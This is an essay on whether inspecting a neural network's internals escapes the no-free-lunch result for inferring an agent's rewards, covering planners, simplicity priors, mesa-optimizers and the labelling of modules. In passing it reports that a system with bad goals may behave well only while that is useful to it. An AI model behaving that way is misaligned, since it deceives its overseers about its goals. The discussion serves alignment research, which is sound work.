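# Whether finding a goal inside a neural network escapes the no-free-lunch result for inferring values

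## The impossibility result and what it assumes

Inverse reinforcement learning is machine learning that infers what an agent wants from what it does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a no-free-lunch result for it, meaning that no method can succeed without assumptions that the data do not contain. Even if an observer knows all of an agent's behaviour, that behaviour fits every possible account of what the agent wants, as long as the observer may choose a matching account of how well or badly the agent pursues it. The theorem concerns only behaviour, but an observer of a neural network can also inspect every number in the network and every step of its computation. If a researcher finds a component that seems to hold the network's goal, the question is whether this finding gets around the theorem or whether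 calling what the component holds a "goal" relies on an assumption that the inspection did not supply.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes down a reward, a running score, and a system learns by trial and error to collect as much of it as it can. The reward for chess is easy to write (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw), but it is far from clear what to write for cleaning a table. Inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell introduced in 2000, learns the reward from demonstrations instead. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is its largest published real-world use. Google Maps fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. They also state the premise that inverse reinforcement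 learning shares with an older, related field in econometrics, that people choose to maximise expected reward, given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann asked what happens when an observer drops that premise.

### Policies, planners and rewards

The setting is an environment with states, actions, and probabilities for which state follows each action. A *policy*, written π, is the complete mapping from situations to actions, so it contains everything anyone could learn from behaviour. A *reward function* R gives every action in every state a score between −1 and 1, and represents what the agent wants. A *planner* p is a function from reward functions to policies, and represents all of the agent's rationality and biases. A planner and a reward function form a *decomposition* of the policy if p(R) = π.

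The policies here are deterministic and depend only on the current state. This is less restrictive than it might seem, because a state can include the whole history up to that point. The observer knows the environment and the policy perfectly, including what the agent would do in situations that never come up, so watching the agent for longer would provide no new information.

A case with two states and two actions is small enough to check by hand. A woman is either stressed or calm, and her policy is to smoke when stressed and abstain when calm. We assume her choice doesn't affect which state comes next, so a rational agent need only pick the higher-scoring action each time. Here are three decompositions of her policy.

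| What she wants | Stressed: smoke / abstain | Calm: smoke / abstain | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cigarette under stress, none otherwise | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Picks the higher score in both states |
| Never to smoke | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | Picks the higher score when calm, the lower when stressed |
| Always to smoke | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | Picks the higher score when stressed, the lower when calm |

Each row gives the same behaviour. The first describes a contented occasional smoker, and the second describes someone whose resolve fails under pressure. The third might describe a keen smoker who is too inhibited to smoke on an ordinary day. A friend would bring her cigarettes if he believed the first row but hide them if he believed the second.

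### The theorem

Armstrong and Mindermann's Theorem 1 generalises the table. For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof uses a constant planner, which returns π whatever reward function it receives. With this planner, the woman smokes when stressed and abstains when calm, whatever numbers fill the four reward cells above. The theorem also states that for every planner p, and every policy π that p can produce from some reward function, there is an R with p(R) = π. So behaviour rules out no reward functions, and it rules out only the planners that could not have produced the policy from any reward function.

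Armstrong and Mindermann themselves call the proof trivial, but it is useful because it shows where the missing information would have to come from. To calculate the probability of the observed policy given some reward function, a statistician has to average over planners, weighting each by its prior probability. Without those weights the probability is undefined, and no amount of observed behaviour can supply them.

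Researchers knew of other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning long before this one, and the two kinds are easy to confuse. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sorted the earlier ambiguities into two classes. Representational ambiguity arises because adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the best behaviour unchanged. This is harmless because the order of preference stays the same. Experimental ambiguity arises when two different reward functions make the same behaviour optimal in the one environment observed. Observing the agent in other environments can resolve it, and Amin and Singh gave an algorithm that identifies a reward function on *d* states to accuracy ε from a number of well-chosen environments that grows only as log(d/ε).

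Both classes presuppose an agent that acts optimally. Recent work finds that even under that sort of assumption, behaviour does not fully determine the reward. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the standard theorem for an expert whose choices are optimal up to a known kind of randomness. Data from a single environment, however rich, determine the reward only up to a "shaping" term. This term is Φ of the present state minus β times the expected Φ of the next, where Φ is any function of the state and β is the discount on future reward. Along any path the added terms cancel except for Φ of the first state, which the agent cannot influence, so its behaviour does not change. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) treats an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer knows only that the agent's average shortfall against the best choice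 shrinks towards zero, the observer can recover the preferred action in each state but, in general, nothing about how the other actions rank. Bounding the error on the whole reward function becomes possible under a stronger assumption, such as Boltzmann rationality, which says that the agent takes better actions exponentially more often.

The ambiguity in Theorem 1 is of a third kind, and new environments do not remove it. Observing the smoker on holiday, in hospital, or in a country where tobacco is illegal adds columns to the table, but for every row there is still a planner that fits the new columns.

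### Why simplicity does not help

Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that an observer can't get around the theorem by preferring simple explanations to contrived ones, although this works against most no-free-lunch theorems. That preference is the natural reply, since nobody would accept the constant planner as an account of a person. Their argument against it begins with three *degenerate decompositions*, which fit the policy trivially by putting everything into the planner or everything into the reward function.

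The first pairs the constant planner, which they call *indifferent*, with a reward function that is zero everywhere. On this account the agent wants nothing and acts only from habit. The second pairs the *greedy* planner, which takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with R_π, the reward function that gives 1 to whatever action the policy takes and 0 to every other action. The agent is then perfectly rational and wants only to do what it does. The third pairs an anti-greedy planner, which takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with −R_π, so the agent fails at every step to get what it wants.

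In the smoker's case, R_π is the first row of the table, and it looks like an ordinary taste only because the example has just two states. For a whole human life, R_π would be a list of what the person would do in every situation, with a 1 beside each entry.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the object. This length depends on the programming language. Between any two languages it differs by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large, and a language could be rigged so that a favoured decomposition had the one-character program "0". To prevent this, they place a condition on the language that involves a few elementary operations: applying a planner to a reward function to get the policy, building the indifferent planner or R_π from a policy, attaching the zero reward or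 the greedy planner, and negating both halves of a pair. Chains of these operations turn any decomposition of π into each of the three degenerate ones, or into its own negative. A language is *c-reasonable* if no such chain lengthens the shortest program by more than c. In most ordinary languages each operation takes a few lines; the greedy planner, for example, is a loop that remembers the best action so far.

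Proposition 7 holds because applying a chain to the simplest decomposition that fits π gives a degenerate decomposition whose program is at most c longer. All three degenerate decompositions are therefore within c of the minimum. Proposition 8 uses only the minus signs. If p and R fit the policy, so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. The complexities of the two pairs differ by at most c. If a person's behavior fits the explanation that she loves her children and mostly acts on it, it also fits the about equally simple explanation that she hates them and is systematically bad at harming them. The same reversal comes up again when an observer can see the mechanism.

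How much follows from "within c" is open to question. The usual way of turning program length into probability halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit, so a gap of ten bits gives odds of about a thousand to one. Neither proposition determines whether the sensible decomposition is the shorter or the longer one. Such a gap hardly helps the observer with the sign reversal, because a difference of a few bits there depends on whether rewards or costs are shorter to write in the chosen language, not on anything about the agent.

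Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise running time. The indifferent planner takes no longer to run than the policy itself. The greedy planner with R_π seems slow, since it has to run the policy once for every available action, but a planner that can read the reward function's source code could recognise R_π and run the policy just once. Capping the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function still allows at least one degenerate decomposition. Some people suggested to them that the planner and reward function should have comparable complexity. This excludes all three degenerate decompositions, but still allows mixtures that use the indifferent planner in one part of the state space and the greedy planner in the rest.

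The results so far are proved, given the condition on languages, and they show that the degenerate decompositions are among the simplest. The conclusion that a preference for simplicity leads away from the reasonable decomposition also requires the reasonable one to be appreciably more complex than the minimum. This is Conjecture 9 in the paper, which Armstrong and Mindermann argue for but do not prove. By "reasonable" they mean in agreement with human judgements about rationality, and they point out that anyone who could define that formally would probably have solved the whole problem already.

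Their main argument is about how much information such a decomposition contains. One can calculate from a planner and a reward function how far the agent falls short of what it wants in every state. This shortfall is trivial for the degenerate decompositions, since it is zero everywhere for the first two and constant for the third. For a real person it contains an enormous amount of detail. In one experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers shifted what they would pay for goods. A reasonable decomposition would have to include the size of that effect and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann add that much of this detail cannot be inferred from the policy even in principle, because judgements of what is irrational differ between cultures, between people in one culture, and in the same person depending on the order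 of the questions. They also take the long failure of philosophers and economists to find a simple rule as evidence that none exists.

These considerations show that the reasonable decomposition is complex, but not that it is more complex than the shortest program for the policy, which the conjecture also requires. Human brains produce human behaviour, so the shortest program for that behaviour might contain something like a real planner working on a real reward function. The degenerate decompositions would then be built on top of that program and be slightly longer, and the detailed facts about bias would add no further complexity. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument makes this seem unlikely but does not rule it out. NeurIPS (2018), the conference that accepted the paper, published a referee's report that raised the same issue. The version under review assumed outright that the information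 about bias is complex even given the policy, which the referee called a strong assumption without justification. After the authors' response, the referee found their explanation convincing and raised the score, while still judging the simplicity argument to be the paper's main new contribution.

### The cost of acting on a guess

An observer usually wants to know the reward function in order to use it, for example to build a system that serves the person. V(π, R) is the expected total reward of a policy π when R is the true reward function. The *regret* of π under R is the highest achievable value of V under R minus V(π, R). Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound on regret from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, by Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017). Under this bound, whatever policy the system follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the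 largest regret that any policy could have under any reward function.

The proof compares each reward function R with its negative, −R. Suppose M and m are the highest and lowest totals that any policy can collect under R. Under −R every total changes sign, so the best achievable total is −m. A policy that collects V under R therefore has a regret of M − V if R is true and V − m if −R is true. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is half of M − m or more. Choosing the R with the largest M − m gives the bound. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Alexander Turner's thesis, gives an example with two states, where being in one earns a reward of 1 and being in the other earns 0, but nobody knows which is which. No policy does better than alternating between the states, which loses half of the attainable value whichever state is rewarded.

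Everitt and colleagues studied a different problem, a robot whose reward sensor may be faulty. Their robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits the sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any fault is possible, the robot cannot tell whether the shower reading is false or the shower really is good and the reading for baking cakes is false. The unknown planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's setting plays the same role as the unknown fault, because it determines how the true reward leads to what the observer sees. The NeurIPS referee thought the two results were so similar that Armstrong and Mindermann's paper should put less emphasis on its own result.

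The bound is a worst case over all reward functions and assigns them no probabilities, so it does not show that a system acting on an inferred reward will probably do harm. The bound is also only one half, although Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the regret as "near-maximal". But the proof requires only one reward function and its negative. An observer who ruled out every degenerate decomposition and every other oddity, but could not tell R from −R, would still face a worst-case regret of at least half the spread between the best and worst outcomes under R. This makes the sign reversal of Proposition 8 the most troublesome alternative for anyone who means to act on the inference.

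### What would have to be added

People regularly judge what others want and when they make mistakes, and these judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. They call these *normative assumptions*, meaning beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They compare the situation to Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone. Boltzmann rationality is one such assumption, but it is too strong for humans because it treats mistakes as random. Under this assumption, someone who makes the same mistake every day appears to want the result. Armstrong and Mindermann hope for a weaker assumption that would still make it possible to infer the rest from data.

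The only evidence the theorem uses is the policy, so any decomposition with p(R) = π fits. A planner is a mathematical function from rewards to policies, so two different procedures that always turn the same rewards into the same policies count as one planner. The simplicity argument does not change this, because Kolmogorov complexity depends on the shortest program that *could* produce an object, whether or not the agent actually runs that program. Armstrong and Mindermann noticed that an agent's algorithm might provide further evidence, and an appendix to their paper describes an imaginary poker player whose algorithm might reveal what her play does not.

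Steven Byrnes, another researcher, later asked in an online discussion whether a complete and perfect model of the human brain would help. He guessed that it would not, unless one also had a function that takes a snapshot of the brain model and returns its beliefs, preferences and biases. Armstrong replied that a post on that issue was about to appear.

Armstrong distinguishes three levels of access an observer can have to an agent. *Black-box* access gives the policy, so the observer can run the agent in any situation and record what it does. *White-box* access adds the algorithm, including its modules and the connections between them, but not what the modules mean, like source code in which every name has been replaced with a random string. *Structured white-box* access adds the names, so the observer knows which module holds beliefs, which holds preferences, and which selects actions.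 An observer can know everything at one level and still find it hard to reach the next. Theorem 1 is about an observer at the first level. Someone who finds a goal inside a network is at the second level, where the observer has the *mechanism*, the actual internal computation, and wants a *label* for part of it. A *bridging assumption* is any premise that lets the observer infer what the agent wants from a description of the mechanism. Normative assumptions are one kind of bridging assumption.

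### What there is to see inside a network

A neural network consists of simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes on a number called its *activation*. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, while the activations change with every input. Anyone with the weights can calculate every activation for any input, so white-box access to a network is complete, unlike any access we have had to a brain. But this access is close to useless in raw form, because the weights of a large network are billions of unlabelled numbers.

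Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to turn those numbers into an algorithm that a person can follow. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) repeats a comparison by Chris Olah, a founder of the field, with reverse-engineering a compiled program. The comparison is apt here because compilation normally discards the programmer's variable names. There have been successes on a small scale. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) mentions a small network that learned to add numbers on a clock face, where the count starts again after the highest number. People would do this by carrying, but the network used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers understood the method only in retrospect.

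A *feature* is an interpretable property that the network encodes, such as the presence of a curve in an image. Researchers usually identify it with a direction in the space of activations, meaning a pattern across many neurons. A *circuit* is a set of features, with the weights that connect them, that is enough to carry out some task. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka divide methods for studying a network's internals into those that observe and those that intervene. Observational methods record activations and weights without changing the network. In an *intervention*, the researcher sets some internal state to a chosen value and watches what the rest of the network does.

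Sharkey and colleagues describe two approaches to studying a network. In reverse engineering, a researcher breaks the network into parts, forms a hypothesis about what each part does, and tests it. In the concept-based approach, the researcher starts with a concept and looks for a component that matches it. Someone who sets out to find a network's goal is using the concept-based approach, and has chosen the label before seeing the part.

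Even the first step of reverse engineering a network, dividing it into parts, involves a choice. Many neurons, the obvious candidates for parts, respond to several unrelated things. Sharkey and colleagues report the same of attention heads, which a language model uses to move information between words, and they cite evidence that some representations spread over several layers. A researcher therefore can't tell from the wiring diagram alone where one component ends and the next begins, and has to decide that before asking which component, if any, is the goal.

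## The argument that seeing the mechanism removes the ambiguity

Suppose researchers overcome these difficulties, so that everyone accepts how they divide a network into parts and they can follow each step of its computation from input to action. We would naturally expect them to know the network's goal, even if its behaviour left the question open.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) clearly states the idea behind this expectation. It calls a system an *optimizer* if the system searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal structure. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer because it does not search for ways to do so. The paper also distinguishes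 two objectives. The *behavioural objective* is whatever perfect inverse reinforcement learning would recover from the system's behaviour. Even a bottle cap has one, the degenerate reward function R_π, which rewards it for doing whatever it does. The *mesa-objective* is the objective an optimizer actually uses to select its outputs, and it depends entirely on the system's internal workings.

A recent experiment shows how behaviour alone can leave a model's goal unclear. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model navigate small grid mazes to a goal square. In some mazes they placed a key that opened nothing. The model picked up the key in 17% of these runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The model may value keys slightly, or its only goal may be to reach the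 square and it is easily distracted. Arghal and colleagues describe the key as a distractor, but measuring the model against the shortest route assumes that reaching the goal square is its only goal. They also point out that a system that keeps failing at a task may lack the ability rather than the goal, and that a system with bad goals may behave well while this is useful to it. They conclude that behavioural tests are not enough and that researchers also have to examine the system's internals.

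### The argument step by step

The argument that looking inside gets around the no-free-lunch result has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The theorem concerns policies, and many mechanisms share one policy.
2. A true decomposition must match how the mechanism computes its actions, as well as which actions it takes.
3. Degenerate decompositions do not match how the mechanism computes its actions.
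4. So complete interpretability, meaning a full understanding of the mechanism, selects the reasonable decomposition.

Premise 1 is correct, and Armstrong himself gives a good example in his post on the anchoring bias, *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*. An agent looks at an object X, hears a random number n between 0 and 99, and says how much it would pay. Its answer is always ¾V(X) + ¼n, where V(X) is its valuation of the object. The valuation is the average of three modules, which measure how much the agent needs the object, how it feels on seeing it, and how the object compares with similar ones. The random number could enter through any of these modules, and because the agent adds them together, the price would be the same. An observer who knew the whole policy could not tell which one it was.

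Armstrong thinks it matters which module n enters through. A random number has no bearing on how much someone needs a bottle of wine, so if n enters through the need module, its influence looks like an error. If n enters through the emotion module, it is at least superficially plausible that the agent enjoys naming a price close to a number it has just heard. The same behaviour would then express a taste instead of a bias. One reader of the post doubted whether he would care about an internal difference that could never show up in behaviour. But someone who wanted to help the agent might care, because they should correct an error in the price but leave a taste alone.

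The example also makes premise 2 attractive. An account on which the agent ignores its needs and feelings and follows a fixed table of prices would predict every price correctly, but would be wrong about how the agent arrives at them. The proof of Theorem 1 relies on such an account, the constant planner. Someone who accepts premise 2 can therefore accept the theorem and still say, correctly, that as stated it does not apply to an observer who has seen the mechanism. That leaves the question of whether a similar result holds for mechanisms.

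### Alice's two programs

Armstrong and Mindermann give the best-known example in favour of escape in an appendix to their paper. Alice is playing poker against Bob and must either call, which means matching his bet and comparing hands, or fold. She holds two kings, and the shared cards on the table are a seven, two tens, a queen and a king, which gives her a full house. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is one of the 990 pairs he might have. But he has been playing this hand very confidently.

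Alice calls. She may want to win Bob's money, in which case she is trusting the odds. She may instead be attracted to Bob and hope to flatter him by letting him win a large pot, in which case she is taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens. In this hand, the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other. *Poker example not deducing someone's preferences* explains that her action constrains the combination of her beliefs and preferences but neither of them alone.

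Now suppose that an observer can read the program that Alice runs, and that it is one of these two.

| | Program I | Program II |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | P_win = card_estimate(Alice's cards, shared cards) | P_win = player_estimate(Bob's behaviour) |
| Call if | P_win > 0.5 | P_win < 0.5 |
| Otherwise | Fold | Fold |

Program I works out Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is good. Program II works it out from Bob's manner and calls if the chance is poor. It seems obvious that the first Alice wants money and the second wants Bob, so seeing the mechanism appears to resolve an ambiguity about her goal that her action left open.

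But if "P_win" is renamed "P_lose" throughout Program II, the program computes P_lose from Bob's behaviour and calls if P_lose is below 0.5. Alice now calls when she thinks she is unlikely to lose, as a person who wants money would. When Bob acts confident, player_estimate returns a low number. Under the old name this meant that she expected to lose, but now it means that she expects to win, so she must be taking Bob's confidence for a bluff. If he looked nervous, she would take that as a sign of strength. This is an odd way to judge an opponent, though it would be accurate for some.

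The renamed version produces the same numbers at every step and the same final action for every input. As with the pairs in Proposition 8, the reward function has changed sign and the account of how Alice pursues it has changed to compensate. Neither reading is degenerate in the sense defined earlier, because in both Alice has a real aim and a real way of estimating her chances. So even if premises 1 to 3 were all true, the conclusion would not follow, because ruling out the degenerate decompositions leaves at least two others, one in which Alice wants to win and one in which she does not.

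Programs I and II have different policies. If Bob became nervous, Program I would still call and Program II would fold, so an observer could learn which of the two she runs just by watching more hands. The observer could not distinguish Program II from its renamed version by watching more hands or by reading the code.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that reading Alice's preferences from her program works only if the observer is confident that names such as P_win and player_estimate mean what they seem to mean. They identify this as the old problem of *symbol grounding*, which asks how symbols inside a system get their meaning. With a human, the observer would have to ground whatever serves as symbols in the brain. They add in a footnote that in practice we could find out what a human Alice wanted by watching her in other circumstances, such as when she knew Bob's hand, but only by using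 the normative assumptions we already make about people.

### What might fix the meaning of a variable

Armstrong went further into the problem in *Figuring out what Alice wants part II*. The program there combines both ways of judging the hand:

P_win = a · h₁(Alice's cards, shared cards) + (1 − a) · h₂(Bob's behaviour)

h₁ estimates Alice's chance of winning assuming Bob has a random hand, h₂ estimates it from Bob's manner, and *a* sets how much weight each gets. Alice then compares P_win with 0.5. In the hand described above, the cards favour her and Bob's manner does not, which gives four cases.

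| She calls if P_win is | a | P_win | Action | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 1 | high | calls | Wants to win and expects to |
| above 0.5 | 0 | low | folds | Wants to win but expects to lose |
| below 0.5 | 1 | high | folds | Wants to lose but expects to win |
| below 0.5 | 0 | low | calls | Wants to lose and expects to |

We can't safely read Alice's beliefs from *a* and her wants from the direction of the comparison, because both readings depend on how we interpret h₁ and h₂. Armstrong finds h₁ fairly safe to interpret, because its output rises as her hand improves relative to a random one, but we know only that h₂ varies with how confident Bob appears. If Alice takes Bob for a good bluffer, the Alice in the second row still folds, but now she folds in order to lose.

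Armstrong suggests two discoveries that would justify reading h₂ as an estimate of Alice's chances of winning. One is that its output is higher when her cards are better. The other is that it learns from results, so that after Bob turns out to have had a good hand, its output for that kind of behaviour falls. If the number in Program II rose with the strength of Alice's hand, or moved towards 1 after hands that she won, "P_win" would be the better name for it, and calling when it is low would show that she wanted to lose.

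But the learning test relies on an assumption of its own, as another of Armstrong's examples shows. In the game Codenames, Bob says a word and his teammate Alice guesses which card he means. He says "Aquatic", meaning "Dolphin". Alice's program contains a map of how closely Bob associates words with one another, and it picks the card the map places nearest to his word, which is "New York". After every round, the program corrects the map in a way that moves it further from Bob's real associations. Armstrong admits that on this evidence "Negative_Bob_wordmap" might be a better name for the map, and Alice would then be trying to lose. He thinks we could still say that she is trying to win and failing if the map belonged to a larger model of Bob that she used whenever she saw him or thought about him.

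So learning in the right direction is good evidence about what a variable means only if Alice is reasonably good at learning. This is an assumption about her rationality, of the kind that Theorem 1 showed an observer of behaviour would need, though it may be a mild one. Armstrong thinks that if a program is rich and detailed enough, and the agent deals successfully with the world, only a few interpretations of its symbols will make sense. But if one of these has Alice wanting the opposite of what she actually wants, an observer who means to help her is not much better off.

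### Whether the theorem carries over to mechanisms

Armstrong has given two answers to this question that seem to conflict. In *Beyond algorithmic equivalence*, he writes that the no-free-lunch result still applies when one looks inside the algorithm, because one can replace the set of planners with the set of algorithms that turn reward functions into policies. In a discussion under *Figuring out what Alice wants*, he writes that looking inside the algorithm breaks the result, because two algorithms with the same policy can have different preferences.

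The argument for the first answer is incomplete. Replacing planners with algorithms gives the observer more hypotheses to choose from, but the policy is still the only evidence. An observer who knows the mechanism has more evidence. A constant algorithm that ignores the reward function would fit the policy, but the agent might not run that algorithm.

A short post called *An algorithm with preferences* treats the agent's whole program, A, as the evidence. Interpreting A means rewriting it as B(u), where B is a program that takes an input and u is a particular input that represents what the agent wants. B(u) must be the same program as A, rather than just produce the same actions. The post notes that people often start with the agent already written as B(u), which hides the step of interpretation.

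This requirement is still too weak. For any u, let B be the program that ignores its input and runs A. Then B(u) is A, and the proof of Theorem 1 works again with programs in place of policies.

A defender will answer that u must be something A contains and uses, which excludes a B that ignores its input. But many parts of a program meet that requirement. In Program I, an observer could remove the threshold of 0.5, the ">" sign or the function card_estimate, and each time the remaining program would need the missing piece as input. We would say that the ">" sign concerns what Alice wants and card_estimate concerns what she believes, but both satisfy A = B(u), so we can't use the equation to distinguish them.

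Another participant in the discussion of *Figuring out what Alice wants* raised a related difficulty. Armstrong had proposed that a person's preferences begin as judgements of better and worse inside the models the person uses to think about situations. The participant replied that someone predicting a friend's behaviour also has a model of the friend, which includes the friend's judgements of better and worse. An observer could correctly identify these as preferences and still be wrong about whose they were. Armstrong's second answer leaves room for this kind of problem, because he says in the same passage that his approach makes the normative assumption that the judgements in an agent's models correspond to its actual preferences.

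The philosophy paper *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the more general task *computational interpretation*, which means solving for a system's beliefs, desires and similar attitudes given the algorithm it runs, its computational states and the relevant facts about its environment. The paper presents this as a successor to radical interpretation, a project of the 1970s. In David Lewis's version of that project, the interpreter starts from the physical facts about a person and so can use internal mechanisms, which Donald Davidson's version does not allow. The environment matters for Alice too, since an interpreter could tell P_win from P_lose by how the number relates to the hands she actually wins.

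### A network that scores its actions

Premise 3 is that the degenerate decompositions are always false descriptions of the mechanism, as they have seemed to be so far. A simple counterexample is a machine that stores one action for each situation and looks it up. The indifferent planner with a zero reward function describes this machine exactly, because the machine only retrieves stored actions. A defender can exclude this case by restricting the argument to systems that really do pursue something, but an ordinary neural network is harder to exclude.

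Consider a network that plays chess in the following way. It takes in a position s and computes a score f(s, a) for each legal move a. A final step, called *argmax*, picks the move with the highest score. We assume there are no ties and no randomness, so the policy is

π(s) = argmaxₐ f(s, a).

This has the form of the greedy planner, which turns any reward function R into the policy argmaxₐ R(s, a). If R is f, scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the greedy planner produces π. The scores and the greedy planner are therefore a decomposition of the network's policy.

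They are also real parts of the mechanism. An engineer could point to the layers that compute the scores and to the line of code that picks the highest. She could record the scores as the network runs, or change one and see a different move. By the standard of premise 2, this decomposition matches how the network computes its actions about as well as any could.

Yet the greedy reading has the same fault as the degenerate pair of the greedy planner and R_π. Suppose that the network gives three moves the scores 0.8, 0.3 and −0.6 and plays the first, which loses a rook two moves later. Most people would say that it wants to win and has misjudged the position. On the greedy reading, it wanted to play that move more than any other, and did so. The scores contain more detail than R_π, which would replace them with 1, 0 and 0, but both make the network perfectly rational in every position, so all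 of its blunders count as preferences.

The definition of an optimizer does not clearly exclude this reading. The network compares possible outputs and selects the one that scores highest on a function it represents. Hubinger and colleagues say that image classifiers are not in general optimizers, but a typical classifier also scores each possible label and chooses the one with the highest score. Presumably they mean more by "search" than picking the largest number from a short list, but they do not say how much more. They also note in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective.

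Anyone defending premise 3 has to explain why the scores are not the goal. Inspection can show whether a component meets a given requirement for being the goal, but the requirement is a bridging assumption.

One possible reason is that the scores predict something else. In Q-learning, a common method of reinforcement learning, training adjusts each score towards the total reward that will follow the action. The goal would then be the reward, and the scores would be the network's estimates of how well each move serves it. This is a sensible account of how the scores arose, but the reward was part of the training program. Hubinger and colleagues point out that after training, the network's actions no longer depend on the training objective. If nothing inside the finished network represents the reward, then rejecting the scores leaves no component to call the goal, and complete interpretability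 does not select a reasonable decomposition either.

Some networks may have more internal structure. Hubinger and colleagues describe a network that predicts the outcomes of various plans and searches for plans that lead to a desired one. If such a network also chose its move by scoring the options and taking the highest-scoring one, an observer could divide it either between the desired outcome and the search or between the final scores and the argmax. Most of us would prefer the division that goes deeper, but both match the mechanism, which is all that premise 2 requires.

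A different reason is that scores for actions mix beliefs with wants. Suppose Alice gives calling a score of w(P − 0.5), where P is her estimated chance of winning, and w is 1 if she wants money and −1 if she wants Bob. If she wants money and puts her chances at 0.9, the score is 0.4. If she wants Bob and puts her chances at 0.1, the score is again 0.4. Finding this number in her head would reveal only the same combination of belief and preference that her action had already revealed. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes that a goal must both control rational behaviour and combine systematically with other representations. For example, a person who wants to run the Boston marathon keeps that goal when she learns of a new way to qualify, but changes what she does. The chess network's scores do not seem to meet this condition, since whatever the network has learned about chess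 is already mixed into them. A defender might instead ask for a component that one could overwrite with a new target and still get skilful play towards it, which is the idea behind retargetability.

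## Why the same mechanism can carry different labels

The scores in the chess network were hard to classify because the network had already combined what it had learned with its goal. In a 2020 post, *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong argues that the problem remains even when an agent has separate modules for beliefs, preferences and action selection, because an observer who knows the whole wiring diagram can still assign those three labels in several ways.

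In his diagram, observations feed two modules, and both feed a third, which produces the action. An observer with white-box access sees everything in the diagram except the labels.

For example, a robot has to open one of two doors. Its modules X and Y both receive the camera image, and each outputs one number per door. Module Z multiplies each door's two numbers and opens the door with the larger product.

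| | Left door | Right door |
|---|---|---|
| Module X | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Module Y | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Product | 0.27 | 0.16 |

The robot opens the left door. A natural interpretation is that X estimates the chance of finding food behind each door, Y represents how much the robot would like that food, and Z selects the action.

### Swapping two labels

If a label is only a name, an observer can put any label on anything. Armstrong illustrates this by labeling one of the modules "Tuna". An observer could also divide up the insides of the modules and distribute the labels among the pieces. Armstrong excludes such cases with a requirement he calls almost trivial: beliefs and preferences must change with what the agent learns, and both must feed the action selector. In effect, the observer starts with a diagram and accepts only labels that fit its arrows. Armstrong calls requirements like this *structural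 assumptions*. They are bridging assumptions that extend the idea of a normative assumption to beliefs and other features of the agent.

In the robot, this requirement makes Z the selector, but it can't distinguish X from Y. Both X and Y receive an arrow from the observations and send one to Z, so swapping their labels changes none of the arrows. Any other requirement based only on the arrows will fail to distinguish them for the same reason.

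Knowing how Z works does not help either, because 0.9 × 0.3 is the same as 0.3 × 0.9. With the labels exchanged, the robot gives the left door only a 0.3 chance of having food but would value that food at 0.9. The difference matters to anyone who wants to help the robot. If a helper can guarantee food behind one door, the robot would prefer the right door under the first labelling and the left door under the second.

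The symmetry depends on the arrow from observations to preferences. An ideal agent arguably would not change what it wants because of what it sees. If we removed that arrow, the module that receives no observations would have to be the preferences. Armstrong considers this in a footnote but keeps the arrow, because many agents, including humans, are far from ideal. He doesn't want the method to fail because of one stray neuron or line of code, or because two modules share some memory. Removing the arrow could also mislead us, since a module that never receives observations might hold fixed beliefs, such as the rules of a game.

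Armstrong's own remedy is to define the concepts more strictly. For example, we could require preferences to change more slowly than beliefs, which is a step towards defining a goal by its functional role.

### Moving the boundaries

The required diagram does not specify how large modules X, Y and Z should be, so an observer can move the boundaries between them while keeping the diagram's shape. In one of Armstrong's cases, the beliefs and preferences modules shrink until they only pass information along, and the action selector contains everything else.

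The robot's camera cable splits into two branches, one leading to X and the other to Y. An observer could label one branch "beliefs", the other "preferences" and all the machinery after them "action selector". These labels fit because the observations still feed both branches and both still feed the selector, even though the branch labelled "preferences" carries a camera image.

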